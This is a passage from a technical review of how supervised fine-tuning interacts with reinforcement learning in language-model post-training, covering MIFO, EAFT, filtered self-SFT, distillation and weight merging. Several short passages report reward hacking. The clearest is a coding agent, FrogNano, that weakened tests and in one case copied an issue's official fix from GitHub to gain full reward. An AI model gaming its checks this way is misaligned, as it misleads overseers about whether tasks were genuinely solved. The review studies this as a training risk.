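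SFT thus seems to change many weights more than it needs to, while the gain from RL depends on a larger share of the changes RL makes. This suggests that developers can restrict SFT updates without losing much of what the model learns from them. The result doesn't directly show that SFT damages RL skills by overwriting particular weights, because resetting weights at random differs from training them towards new targets. The paper presents overwriting as a hypothesis.

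### The MIFO procedure

The method built on this idea, MIFO, alternates RL with short SFT phases and restricts SFT in three ways:

1. During RL, the model answers each question eight times. If it succeeds at most once and a verified solution from a stronger model exists, the question and that solution go into a buffer.
2. When the buffer is full, MIFO measures how far each block of weights moved during the RL phase. It averages this with a running record from earlier phases, so that blocks important in past rounds also count.
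3. It freezes the half of the blocks with the highest values.
4. It fine-tunes the remaining blocks on the buffer. The loss covers only the fifth of the tokens in each solution at which the model's entropy is highest.
5. It unfreezes all the weights, empties the buffer and returns to RL.

Limiting the questions keeps SFT from training on problems the model already solves. The token filter skips tokens the model already predicts confidently, which also made the weight changes smaller in most layers. Freezing the weights that RL changed most prevents SFT from altering them.

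The ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gives these averages over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| RL alone | 33.0% |
| Alternating RL and SFT | 34.0% |
| Alternating, high-entropy tokens only | 39.2% |
| Alternating, with freezing only | 38.4% |
| Alternating, with both (MIFO) | 40.0% |

Either restriction alone brings most of the benefit of using both, which fits the idea that both work by limiting how much SFT disturbs the model. The comparison with alternating training is slightly uneven, though, because the baseline scores are from ReLIFT, an earlier method that fine-tunes only on questions the model never solves. The choice of questions may therefore account for part of the improvement.

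The ablation also compares only final scores, so it doesn't show how much RL skill each SFT phase removed. It includes no run that freezes a random half of the weights during the full cycle. In a separate test of SFT alone, discarding changes to the weights RL had moved most worked about as well as discarding changes at random. If anything, random discarding did slightly better, which suggests that SFT and RL partly need the same weights. Freezing might therefore help mainly by reducing the total change, whichever weights it protects.

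On the 7-billion-parameter model, MIFO averaged 54.3 percent, compared with 45.5 for RL alone, 50.6 for ReLIFT and 54.1 for SRFT. It used 1.5 percent as much SFT data and 20 percent as much RL data as SRFT. However, the MIFO paper's figure for SFT followed by RL, 49.3 percent, comes from earlier work whose training software contained the bugs described above. The corrected runs by Limozin and colleagues average 58.9 percent on the same six tests. The evidence therefore better supports MIFO as a way to use fewer demonstrations than as a way to get the highest score.

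### Whether update size causes the forgetting

The measurements behind MIFO show that larger weight changes accompany forgetting, but not that they cause it. When the weight changes were compared, the learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL. The AdamW optimiser largely normalises gradient size, so a learning rate ten times higher makes each step roughly ten times as large. Much of the difference in weight changes may come from the learning rate rather than from anything inherent in SFT. The paper acknowledges that the roles of SFT and RL might be reversed if RL made the larger updates.

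Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight change alone is also a poor predictor of forgetting. They tested the claim that RL preserves old skills by changing only a few weights. The updates appeared sparse because bfloat16, a low-precision number format, rounded small changes to zero. Training at higher precision produced equally good models without sparse updates.

Experiments that change the learning rate but keep the demonstrations fixed provide stronger evidence for a causal role. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used outside demonstrations to train Qwen2.5-7B in tool use. A lower learning rate and a smaller batch reduced the tool-use score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on a broad set of older skills.

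They also revisited Chen and colleagues' most severe case of forgetting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's score on MMLU and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' runs, a lower learning rate had reduced both learning and forgetting. Batch size may explain the disagreement. At a fixed number of epochs, smaller batches allow more updates, so the model can still learn the task in small steps.

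A third experiment most closely resembles a sequence of post-training phases. The model learned to answer chemistry questions first and to use tools second. With a higher learning rate and batch size in the second phase, it reached 64.3 percent on tool use but lost most of its chemistry skill. With a lower learning rate and batch size in that phase alone, it learned tool use and kept its chemistry skill, about as well as with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model learns from its own samples.

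The learning rate therefore affects forgetting even when the data are fully off-policy, and some of the damage that earlier studies attributed to outside data came from their training settings. But a lower rate changes several things at once, including how far the weights move, how much the model's outputs shift and how closely the model fits individual tokens, so the result does not show that weight change in particular causes the forgetting.

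Joshi and colleagues also taught the first skill by SFT, whereas the pruning tests suggest that skills gained by RL may be more fragile. Fu and colleagues used a fairly low SFT learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and still saw the RL gain collapse. A decisive test would fine-tune one RL checkpoint on the same demonstrations at several learning rates, and compare how much RL skill each run has lost when it reaches the same level of progress on the new material.

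Until someone runs that test, developers can choose settings by measuring performance on both the new task and older skills. Joshi and colleagues select the run with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older skills, or the run with the largest gain within a fixed limit on forgetting. After RL, the older skills should include the ones RL trained. Developers who select on the new task alone can end up with a run that gained one more point on that task but lost nine points on older skills.

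### Tokens that contradict a confident model

A developer can also keep the learning rate unchanged and reduce the influence of the most disruptive target tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* calls these "confident conflicts", meaning tokens that the model gives a low probability while giving a different token a high one. For example, a demonstration might use "truncated icosahedron" where the model gives "ball" a high probability. Low probability alone does not identify a conflict, because an uncertain model gives every candidate a low probability.

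The method, EAFT, multiplies each token's SFT loss by the model's entropy over its 20 most likely tokens, divided by its maximum, ln 20 (about 3.0). Suppose the model gives the target token a probability of 1 percent, another token 98 percent and a third 1 percent. The entropy is then 0.11 and the weight is 0.04, which reduces the loss from 4.61 to 0.17. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, the weight is 1 and the loss is unchanged.

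In the tests below, the targets for mathematics came from a much larger Qwen model. The general score averages MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to.

| Model and trained domain | Target score: start / SFT / EAFT | General drop in points: SFT / EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 4.6 / 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 3.2 / 1.1 |
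| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 6.0 / 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 / 73.6 / 73.7 | 4.8 / 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 / 61.4 / 60.8 | 6.3 / 3.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter model provides the best evidence because it had the most to learn. EAFT kept nearly all of a 23-point gain and reduced the drop in general performance by about two thirds. In tool use, EAFT achieved only a third of an already small gain, so it may have forgotten less there partly because it learned less.

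Discarding the least uncertain 15 percent of tokens was worse than reducing their weight. Both methods prevented forgetting, but discarding the tokens lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's mathematics score to 65.6 percent, below its starting score. Evidently, some of the conflicting tokens contain part of what the model needs to learn. MIFO discards 80 percent of tokens and still improves performance, possibly because the RL phases in between train the model on what the filter left out.

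SRFT's weighting works in the opposite direction from EAFT's. It reduces the SFT loss when the policy's average entropy is high, on the assumption that a rise is a sign that the demonstrations are disrupting the policy. EAFT uses the entropy at each token and protects the tokens where it is already low.

No EAFT experiment starts from a checkpoint taken right after RL and measures the skill RL added. RL lowers entropy, so such a checkpoint would be confident at most tokens, and outside solutions would often conflict with it. EAFT should protect the RL behaviour in this case, but it could also remove most of the training signal. MIFO's filter avoids this problem because it always trains on the most uncertain fifth of each solution, however confident the model is overall.

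*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT) lists among its limitations that protecting confident predictions also preserves confident mistakes. If RL has taught a model a shortcut that exploits the checker, the model may use that shortcut with near certainty, and EAFT would then reduce the effect of the demonstrations meant to correct it.

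## When SFT on the RL run's own trajectories consolidates

An RL-trained policy is much closer to its own successful trajectories than to another model's demonstrations, so SFT on its own trajectories can minimize the loss with a much smaller change to the policy.

### The target of filtered SFT

Suppose the current policy π solves a prompt with probability p. The responses that survive rejection sampling follow the policy conditioned on success:

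π₊(y | x) = π(y | x)/p if y is correct, and 0 if y is wrong

With enough samples, the SFT loss is lowest when the trained policy equals π₊. Every correct response is 1/p times as likely under π₊ as under π, so the forward KL between them is

KL(π₊ ‖ π) = log(1/p) = −log p

This is 0.11 nats for a prompt the model solves 90 percent of the time, 0.69 at 50 percent and 3.0 at 5 percent. The step is small on prompts the model mostly solves and large on hard ones. After a successful RL phase the model solves most of its training prompts, so SFT has little to change.

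These figures are totals for a whole response. Spread over 1,000 tokens, 0.69 nats is less than 0.001 nats per token. By comparison, a single demonstration token to which the policy assigns 1 percent probability has a loss of 4.6 nats.

By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success multiplies a token's probability by the chance of success after the model writes it, divided by the chance before. If the model writes a token 20 percent of the time, and writing it raises the chance of a correct answer from 50 to 90 percent, its new probability is 20 × 90/50 = 36 percent. Tokens that don't affect the chance of a correct answer keep their old probabilities. Demonstrations from other sources don't preserve those probabilities, so SFT on them changes the model's phrasing as well as its mathematics.

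Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that matching this target exactly never lowers the policy's success rate. The target also gives the largest first-order improvement within a limit on χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probabilities. For whole responses scored by a reliable checker, the relative gain in success and the χ² divergence both equal (1 − p)/p, where p is the old policy's success rate, so the policy changes a lot only when the relative gain is large. When p is 50 percent, both are 1 and the success rate doubles. When p is 90 percent, both are 0.11.

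Real training fits the target imperfectly. Russo shows that if a language model's average loss is Δ nats per response above the minimum, its success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the target's, the same bound as for a KL divergence of Δ. The loss is averaged over all possible successful responses, so a model that has only memorised its training set may not meet the condition. The result also covers only the prompts in the data.

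### A lower bound on the RL objective

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, reach a related conclusion from the RL side. They show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are sparse. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, restate the bound and its main steps:

1. Let u be the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. The trained policy's success rate is the average of u · r over the generating policy's responses, where r is the reward.
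2. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, so the success rate is at least the average of r · (1 + log u).
3. With rewards of 1 and 0, only the successes count, and they make up a share p of the responses. The success rate is therefore at least p · (1 + the average of log u over the successes).

The generating policy is fixed, so the only way to raise this bound is to raise the successes' log-probability under the trained policy, which is what SFT does. Before training on the model's own samples, u is 1 and the bound equals the true success rate, p. At the target, u is 1/p for every success and the bound is p · (1 − log p).

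| Success rate before SFT | KL to the target (nats) | Success rate guaranteed at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 85% |
| 10% | 2.30 | 33% |
| 5% | 3.00 | 20% |

The true success rate at the target is 100 percent in every row, so the bound is nearly exact for prompts the model mostly solves and weak for hard ones. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that the bound is tight only while the trained policy matches the one that generated the data. Sampling new data from the trained policy makes it tight again.

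With outside demonstrations, the bound is loose from the start. Suppose every demonstration is correct, but on average their log-probability is 50 nats lower under the model than under their source. The bound is then 1 − 50 = −49, which is uninformative because a success rate cannot be negative. SFT can raise the bound a long way while the success rate falls, as it did when Fu and colleagues fine-tuned an RL-trained model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

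Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the examples during training, a variant they call iw-SFT, and report 66.7 percent on AIME 2024. A tighter bound on the trained task does not, however, protect other skills. When *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used iw-SFT as a baseline, mathematics scores rose but the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell to 43.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with DFT, another reweighting method with a tighter bound than SFT. With 10,000 medical training questions, DFT lowered a Llama model's average medical score from 31.4 to 29.2 percent, while plain SFT raised it to 33.4. DFT with a KL penalty raised the score to 42.0.

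Russo shows that filtered SFT matches REINFORCE exactly, apart from step size, only for the first update on fresh samples. Further updates on the same samples move the model towards the successful outputs of the policy that generated them, even if the model has since changed.

### How many trajectories per prompt

A filter that keeps every success fills the dataset with easy prompts. If the model solves 1,000 prompts 90 percent of the time and another 1,000 prompts 10 percent of the time, eight samples per prompt give about 7,200 successes on the easy prompts and 800 on the hard ones. About 430 of the hard prompts contribute no examples, because all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

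The first update is more balanced than these counts, because each success raises the log-odds of solving its prompt by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the prompts did not affect one another, the total push would be 7,200 × 0.1 = 720 on the easy prompts and 800 × 0.9 = 720 on the hard ones. But nine tenths of the training examples would still demonstrate what the model already does, and it could memorise their wording over several epochs.

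Keeping at most one success per prompt changes the counts to about 1,000 for the easy prompts and 570 for the hard ones. Drawing 32 samples for each hard prompt instead of eight would yield at least one success for 97 percent of them. Another option is to keep all the data and change the weights. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces the usual weight of 1 with 1 minus the model's current success probability, so a success probability of 90 percent gives a weight of 0.1 and one of 10 percent gives 0.9. The easy and hard groups would then each have a total weight of 720. The method was designed for reference solutions, but the same weights could apply to RL trajectories.

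Consolidation still needs the easy prompts as rehearsal, and capping the number of trajectories per prompt keeps them in the training data with fewer examples of each. This leaves room for more prompts, which Microsoft AI found more useful than more trajectories for each one.

### Checkpoints, filters and order

The distance to the target depends on the weights from which SFT starts. Suppose RL raised the success rate on a prompt from 5 to 90 percent without changing the relative frequencies of the correct responses. Filtered samples from the RL policy are 0.11 nats from the RL checkpoint but 3.0 nats from the original model. If RL also narrowed the policy to one solution that the original model wrote 1 percent of the time, the distance from the original model grows to 4.6 nats. SFT on the same data therefore has to change the model more when it starts from older weights, as DeepSeek did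 for R1.

Sampling SFT data from several checkpoints can recover skills that the latest one has lost. If an older checkpoint solves a prompt 80 percent of the time and the latest solves it 10 percent of the time, the older one produces on average eight times as many correct samples from the same number of attempts. Keeping only correct samples therefore favours whichever checkpoint has the skill, and developers don't need to identify it in advance. They do have to select separately for qualities the checker doesn't measure, such as clear writing or efficient tool use.

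A stricter filter changes what training optimises. Russo analyses the common practice of counting a response as a success only if its score exceeds a threshold. In a simulated choice among 100 options with random rewards, moderately high thresholds improved the result because one option reliably exceeded them. Very high thresholds made it worse because they favoured options whose rewards were erratic but occasionally very high. Keeping only the responses that a noisy reward model scores highest carries the same risk.

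Shuffling the trajectories before SFT avoids some of the forgetting that Shen and colleagues found with time order.

### FrogNano, a coding agent trained in five RL iterations

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested consolidation on a coding agent that had lost some of its earlier behaviour. The agent, also called FrogNano, is a 4-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.5-4B that Microsoft Research described in September 2026. It was post-trained with five RL iterations and no SFT between them. Each iteration used about 300 synthetic programming tasks and 200 updates, with no KL penalty. Another model wrote the tasks from real code repositories and revised them until the current policy succeeded in about half of its attempts. The fifth iteration used a stronger task writer and somewhat harder tasks.

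The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The table also shows the share of tool-using steps in which the agent made several tool calls, such as reading three files at once.

| | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 39.4% | 49.1% | 53.1% | 56.7% | 59.1% | 61.5% |
| Steps with several tool calls | – | 32.3% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

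The score rose in every iteration while parallel tool calls nearly vanished. The drop in parallel calls coincided with a penalty on long responses introduced in iteration 3, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether the penalty caused it. Later checkpoints also failed some tasks that earlier ones had solved.

They then tried SFT as a separate experiment, which is not part of the released FrogNano:

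1. FrogNano attempted all the training tasks from the five iterations several times, and the team kept the successes.
2. Earlier checkpoints attempted the tasks that FrogNano failed, and their successes joined the dataset.
3. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, extracted information from failed attempts, which the team used to add further trajectories.
4. The team limited the share of early, easy tasks.
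5. During SFT, a reference checkpoint determined the loss for each token. Where its most likely token matched the target, training used a KL loss over its 64 highest-scoring tokens, to preserve entropy. Elsewhere it used the ordinary SFT loss.

One mix, designed for the highest score, used FrogNano itself as the reference. It raised the share of issues solved from 61.5 to 62.3 percent, and the share solved at least once in three tries from 71.0 to 72.3 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, the score rose from 37.6 to 38.1 percent.

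The other mix was meant to restore parallel tool calls. It included extra trajectories from iteration 2, the last checkpoint that often made such calls, and used that checkpoint as the reference. The share of steps with parallel calls rose to 17.7 percent, and the average number of steps per issue fell from 53.5 to 36.6. The score fell to 59.6 percent, slightly above that of iteration 4, which averaged 43.4 steps per issue.

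The gain of 0.8 points in the first mix is too small to be clear evidence of improvement. It amounts to four issues out of 500, and two evaluations of the iteration 3 checkpoint in the same report differ by 1.6 points. The result still suggests that a model can learn from a mixture of its own checkpoints without losing its coding skill, whereas SFT on outside solutions was followed by large losses.

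The change in tool use is too large to be noise, so SFT can bring back a behaviour that RL had almost eliminated. But it restored less than half of the iteration 2 rate and caused a 1.9-point drop. The experiment doesn't show how much of either result came from the older trajectories, the special loss or the help from GPT-5.6-Sol. The team also didn't report how many of the forgotten tasks the consolidated models could solve again.

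### Trajectory-Mixed Supervision

*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of several checkpoints more directly, though with trajectories from SFT instead of RL. In its method, Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, the developer first trains a model with ordinary SFT on correct solutions from Llama-3.3-70B, saving ten evenly spaced checkpoints. Each checkpoint then writes one response to every training prompt. Finally, a fresh copy of the original model trains on a mixture in which 25 percent of the targets are the Llama solutions and the rest are drawn at random from the checkpoints' responses, without filtering out wrong answers.

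The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Final-SFT works like Self-SFT, but uses responses from the last SFT checkpoint instead of from the original model. ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining information from several documents) measure old skills. The last column shows the average drop, in points, on the tasks used in the other training runs.

| Training | MATH | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA | Drop on other tasks |
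|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 80.5 | 53.6 | – |
| SFT on the teacher | 80.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 | 39.2 |
| Self-SFT | 77.4 | 51.8 | 33.1 | 29.3 |
| Final-SFT | 79.6 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Trajectory-Mixed Supervision | 81.1 | 79.2 | 51.7 | 2.3 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 53.1 | 1.9 |

The mixture matched SFT on the new task and came close to GRPO on the old ones. It also kept more variety than SFT. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached a pass@100 of 74.0 percent with the mixture, compared with 66.0 after SFT and 73.9 after GRPO. In a small tool-use trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, the mixture scored 67.9 percent on the new task and lost 2.6 points on other tasks, while SFT scored 66.2 and lost 29.4.

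Khan and colleagues attribute the benefit to training targets that stay close to the model throughout training and include many valid solutions. Their comparison of checkpoints complicates the claim about closeness. Sampling only from the early checkpoints gave an average score of 64.7 percent on the new tasks and a drop of 4.5 points on other tasks. Sampling from all ten gave 70.8 percent and a drop of 2.3 points, and sampling only from the late ones gave 71.9 percent and a drop of 2.0 points.

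Training on responses from late checkpoints alone caused a drop of 2.0 points, while Final-SFT, which uses only the last checkpoint, caused a drop of 35.1. Neighbouring checkpoints near the end of a run should produce similar text, so closeness to the original model can hardly explain the difference. Overfitting is a more likely cause, as with Self-SFT, because Final-SFT has one response per prompt while the late-checkpoint mixture has several. Training on ten samples per prompt from the last checkpoint would test this, but the study doesn't include such a run.

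If this explanation is right, a developer who consolidates after RL should collect several different successful responses to each prompt, even if they all come from one checkpoint. The result is consistent with Chen and colleagues, who found little forgetting after SFT on responses from a whole GRPO run. But neither study tests how well the method preserves a skill that RL had added.

### What can go wrong

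A correct answer can rest on flawed reasoning. Suppose a model answering four-option multiple-choice questions finds a sound solution 10 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. Correct guesses then make up 22.5 percent of all attempts and 69 percent of the responses that pass the filter. SFT on these responses trains the model to present guesses as reasoning. Using open-ended questions reduces this problem, and so does having a second model grade the reasoning, as in *HY-Embodied-0.5*.

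Shortcuts that exploit the checker are more dangerous because they succeed more reliably than honest attempts. If the model uses a shortcut in 3 percent of attempts and it always works, shortcuts make up 6 percent of the successes on a prompt where honest attempts succeed half the time, and 38 percent on a prompt where honest attempts succeed 5 percent of the time. Giving more weight to hard prompts therefore also gives more weight to shortcuts.

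Kim and colleagues judged that about 2 to 3 percent of FrogNano's test trajectories contained attempts at such shortcuts, mostly by weakening tests, and they report that safeguards blocked all of them. Yet their appendix includes an example, labelled as confirmed and effective, in which the agent downloaded the official fix for an issue from GitHub and submitted essentially the same code. It received full reward, so a filter based on test results would keep this trajectory.

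SFT can also copy habits unrelated to success. FrogNano began by searching for TypeScript files on 82 percent of training prompts, although the tasks used only Python. The search does not harm the final answer, so training only on successful trajectories would leave the habit in place.

Old trajectories can undo recent progress even when all of them are correct. If an early checkpoint's responses differ from the current policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the difference over 5,000 tokens is 50 nats, compared with 0.11 nats for fresh successes on a prompt solved 90 percent of the time. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training on successes alone keeps the policy close to the source of the data, which limits progress until the developer samples again. Trajectories from old checkpoints are therefore most useful for skills that the latest checkpoint has lost and its own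 samples no longer demonstrate.

Filtered SFT can also reduce the variety of correct solutions when the sample is small, although in theory it preserves their relative frequencies. If one method accounts for 5 percent of a prompt's correct responses, a sample of eight correct responses will omit it 66 percent of the time, and SFT will then raise the probability of the other methods at its expense. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) identifies this reliance on a finite pool of samples, which the model can overfit, as a main difference between rejection-sampling SFT and methods that keep drawing new samples. Capping the number of successes per prompt makes the problem worse unless the developer selects solutions that differ from one another.

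## Distillation, weight merging and adapters as alternatives to the SFT step

On-policy distillation replaces the fixed responses of the SFT step with new samples from the model in training (the student). An RL-trained model acts as the teacher and scores each token. Several large open models released in 2026 use distillation where DeepSeek-R1 and MAI-Thinking-1 used SFT. Developers can also average the weights of several checkpoints without further training, or store each skill in a small adapter.

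### One step of on-policy distillation

1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. It generates no text of its own, so this takes a single pass through the teacher.
3. Each token receives the advantage log π_T(y_t | s_t) − log π_S(y_t | s_t), where π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student and s_t is the prompt plus the tokens so far.
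4. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

If the student gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the teacher gives them 80, 15 and 5 percent, the advantages are 0.47, −0.69 and −1.39. Weighted by the student's probabilities, they average −0.25, which is the negative of the reverse KL between student and teacher at that position. Raising the average advantage therefore lowers the reverse KL, which takes the place of the reward. When the student matches the teacher, every advantage is zero.

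Unlike GRPO, distillation gives each token its own advantage and needs only one response per prompt. But it has no independent check on correctness, so a student also learns its teacher's mistakes.

SFT on the teacher's responses trains the student only on contexts the teacher produced. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) argues that such a student gets no guidance in the situations its own errors lead to. A model that has to work across many domains will often reach such situations.

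### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University in China, goes through SFT and then RL for reasoning, agentic tasks and general conversation, in that order. Each new objective can erode earlier skills, so *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) adds a final distillation stage to recover them. The teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages, and the prompts come from each teacher's RL training data. With a group size of 1, meaning one response per prompt, a batch of 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 different prompts.

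*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places distillation between RL phases. NVIDIA's model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token. It first undergoes RL on instruction following and on a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output. Distillation then restores what these phases damaged, before further RL on human preferences, long documents, programming and software engineering.

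For each category of benchmark, the team picks the checkpoint with the best validation score as the teacher. The mathematics teacher is the SFT checkpoint from before any RL, since some kinds of RL shorten the model's reasoning and lower its entropy, which can hurt its performance in mathematics. All the teachers come from the same SFT model, so they share the student's vocabulary, which token-by-token scoring requires.

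Training usually converged within 40 to 50 steps. In a run on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 percent within 30 steps, matching the teacher, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. The difference was larger on ArenaHard v2, which tests open-ended requests:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
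| RL on human preferences | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RL on human preferences | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

This comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because one of the teachers had already been trained with RL on human preferences and the table does not count that teacher's training. It does show that, once a good teacher exists, copying its skill takes far fewer steps than learning the skill again by RL.

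### Merging many specialists

Distillation can also merge specialists trained in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline much like that of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, except that distillation entirely replaces the stage of RL on mixed domains. Each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO in its own domain. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. More than ten teachers then supervise one student, with the loss

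L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_S ‖ π_i)

where π_i is the i-th teacher and wᵢ its weight. Applied to every prompt, this formula would pull the student towards a compromise. If two equally weighted teachers preferred opposite answers at 90 to 10, the loss would be lowest at 50–50. DeepSeek's description is more selective, with the student following the mathematics teacher on mathematics and the coding teacher on programming. Upstage, the Korean company behind Solar Open 2, makes the selection explicit by assigning each prompt to exactly one of twelve specialists.

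Developers compute the KL differently. GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use only the token the student sampled. In the three-token example, this gives an estimate of −0.47, 0.69 or 1.39, depending on the token, when the true reverse KL is 0.25. The estimates are right on average but noisy, and DeepSeek found that the noise often made training unstable. DeepSeek and Upstage therefore compare the two models' probabilities over the entire vocabulary, which gives 0.25 every time. Yang and colleagues instead kept the single-token estimate, which takes less compute, and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps, when gradients were largest.

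Upstage also leaves out any reward for correct answers. The company considers another reward largely redundant because RL has already shaped the teachers, and leaving it out removes an opportunity for reward hacking. However, the student then has less chance to surpass its teachers.

In their descriptions of the distillation stage, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2 give no scores from just before and just after it. Their strong final results therefore don't show how much of each specialist's skill the distilled model kept, or whether SFT on the same specialists' trajectories would have done as well.

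### Four methods compared on one model

ACLArena, published in September 2026, also compares ways to repair the losses from its four-stage sequence. Wang and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, throughout. The table shows accuracy in percent on one test per domain. In NQ (Natural Questions), the model answers factual questions with a search engine, and in τ³-Retail it serves simulated shop customers.

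| Model | AIME 2026 | NQ | τ³-Retail | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After e-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instruction following (final model) | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Final model + distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Final model + SFT on specialists' trajectories | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
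| Average of the four stage checkpoints | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Routed adapters | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |
| Separate specialist for each domain | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |

### Distillation and SFT in ACLArena

For distillation, the four stage checkpoints served as teachers and each prompt went to the teacher for its domain. The loss at each token was

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) + 0.5 · KL(π_T ‖ π_S)

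with the second term, a forward KL, applied only where the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.3 and only over its 16 most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues added this term because reverse KL alone had failed when they distilled the search checkpoint into the e-commerce one. Responses grew until all of them hit the length limit, and the test score fell to zero. At some tokens that connect or end parts of a response, the advantage was around −10, which means that the teacher considered the token about 22,000 times less likely than the student did. The student learned to avoid such tokens and stopped finishing its answers. Forward KL alone was stable but taught the student less.

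Distillation with the combined loss recovered all 11.7 points the model had lost on search since the search stage, and 11.0 of the 15.6 points it had lost on AIME. The IF-Eval score hardly changed. The retail score fell by 1.9 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs.

For SFT, Wang and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each domain from the base model. Each specialist answered its domain's prompts, and a filter kept the correct, well-formed and sufficiently varied trajectories. The final model then trained on these with the usual loss, −Σ log π(y_t | s_t). This restored search and mathematics performance slightly better than distillation did, but it lowered the IF-Eval score from 84.8 to 53.6 percent and the retail score from 29.6 to 22.3 percent. The average over the four tests fell from 39.5 percent before any repair to 36.6 percent after SFT, whereas distillation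 raised it to 44.7 percent.

Instruction following supplied about 226,000 of the 559,000 trajectories, more than any other domain, so a shortage of examples does not explain the fall on IF-Eval. When Wang and colleagues applied the same SFT to the base model, it reached only 57 to 62 percent on IF-Eval. SFT evidently transferred only part of the specialist's skill, and it replaced the stronger skill that the final model had learned through RL.

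SFT from the base model and SFT from the final model changed the weights in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.05 for SFT on unrelated tasks. SFT typically changed the weights 3 to 7 times as much as RL or distillation, and SFT on the mixed trajectories changed them most. SFT thus moved the model towards much the same weights from either starting point, while distillation made a small correction to the existing model.

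The comparison is also uneven because the teachers differed. Instruction following was the last stage, so its teacher in distillation was the student's own starting checkpoint. On those prompts, every advantage began at zero and became non-zero only as training on the other domains changed the student. Distillation therefore only had to preserve the skill, whereas SFT trained the model to imitate a specialist with a different history. SFT on trajectories from the same stage checkpoints would be a fairer comparison, and earlier results for SFT on a model's own samples suggest that it would lose less. DeepSeek-R1's second SFT step raised its IF-Eval score by 6 points, so SFT on RL trajectories doesn't always damage instruction following.

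Distillation may be able to repair so much with small changes because the student still agrees with the teacher on most tokens. Wang and colleagues took text that the mathematics checkpoint had written on AIME problems and had the later checkpoints predict it token by token. After all four stages, the model's first choice still matched the mathematics checkpoint's at 98 percent of tokens, although its AIME score had fallen by 60 percent. About five sixths of the mismatches were at the 5 percent of tokens where the mathematics checkpoint had been uncertain, such as choices between ways to continue. Advantages are close to zero where student and teacher agree, so distillation can concentrate on the few decisions that changed.

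### Averaging the weights

Weight merging needs no training once the checkpoints exist. If θ₀ is the base model's weights and θ_k the weights of checkpoint k, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ_k λ_k (θ_k − θ₀)

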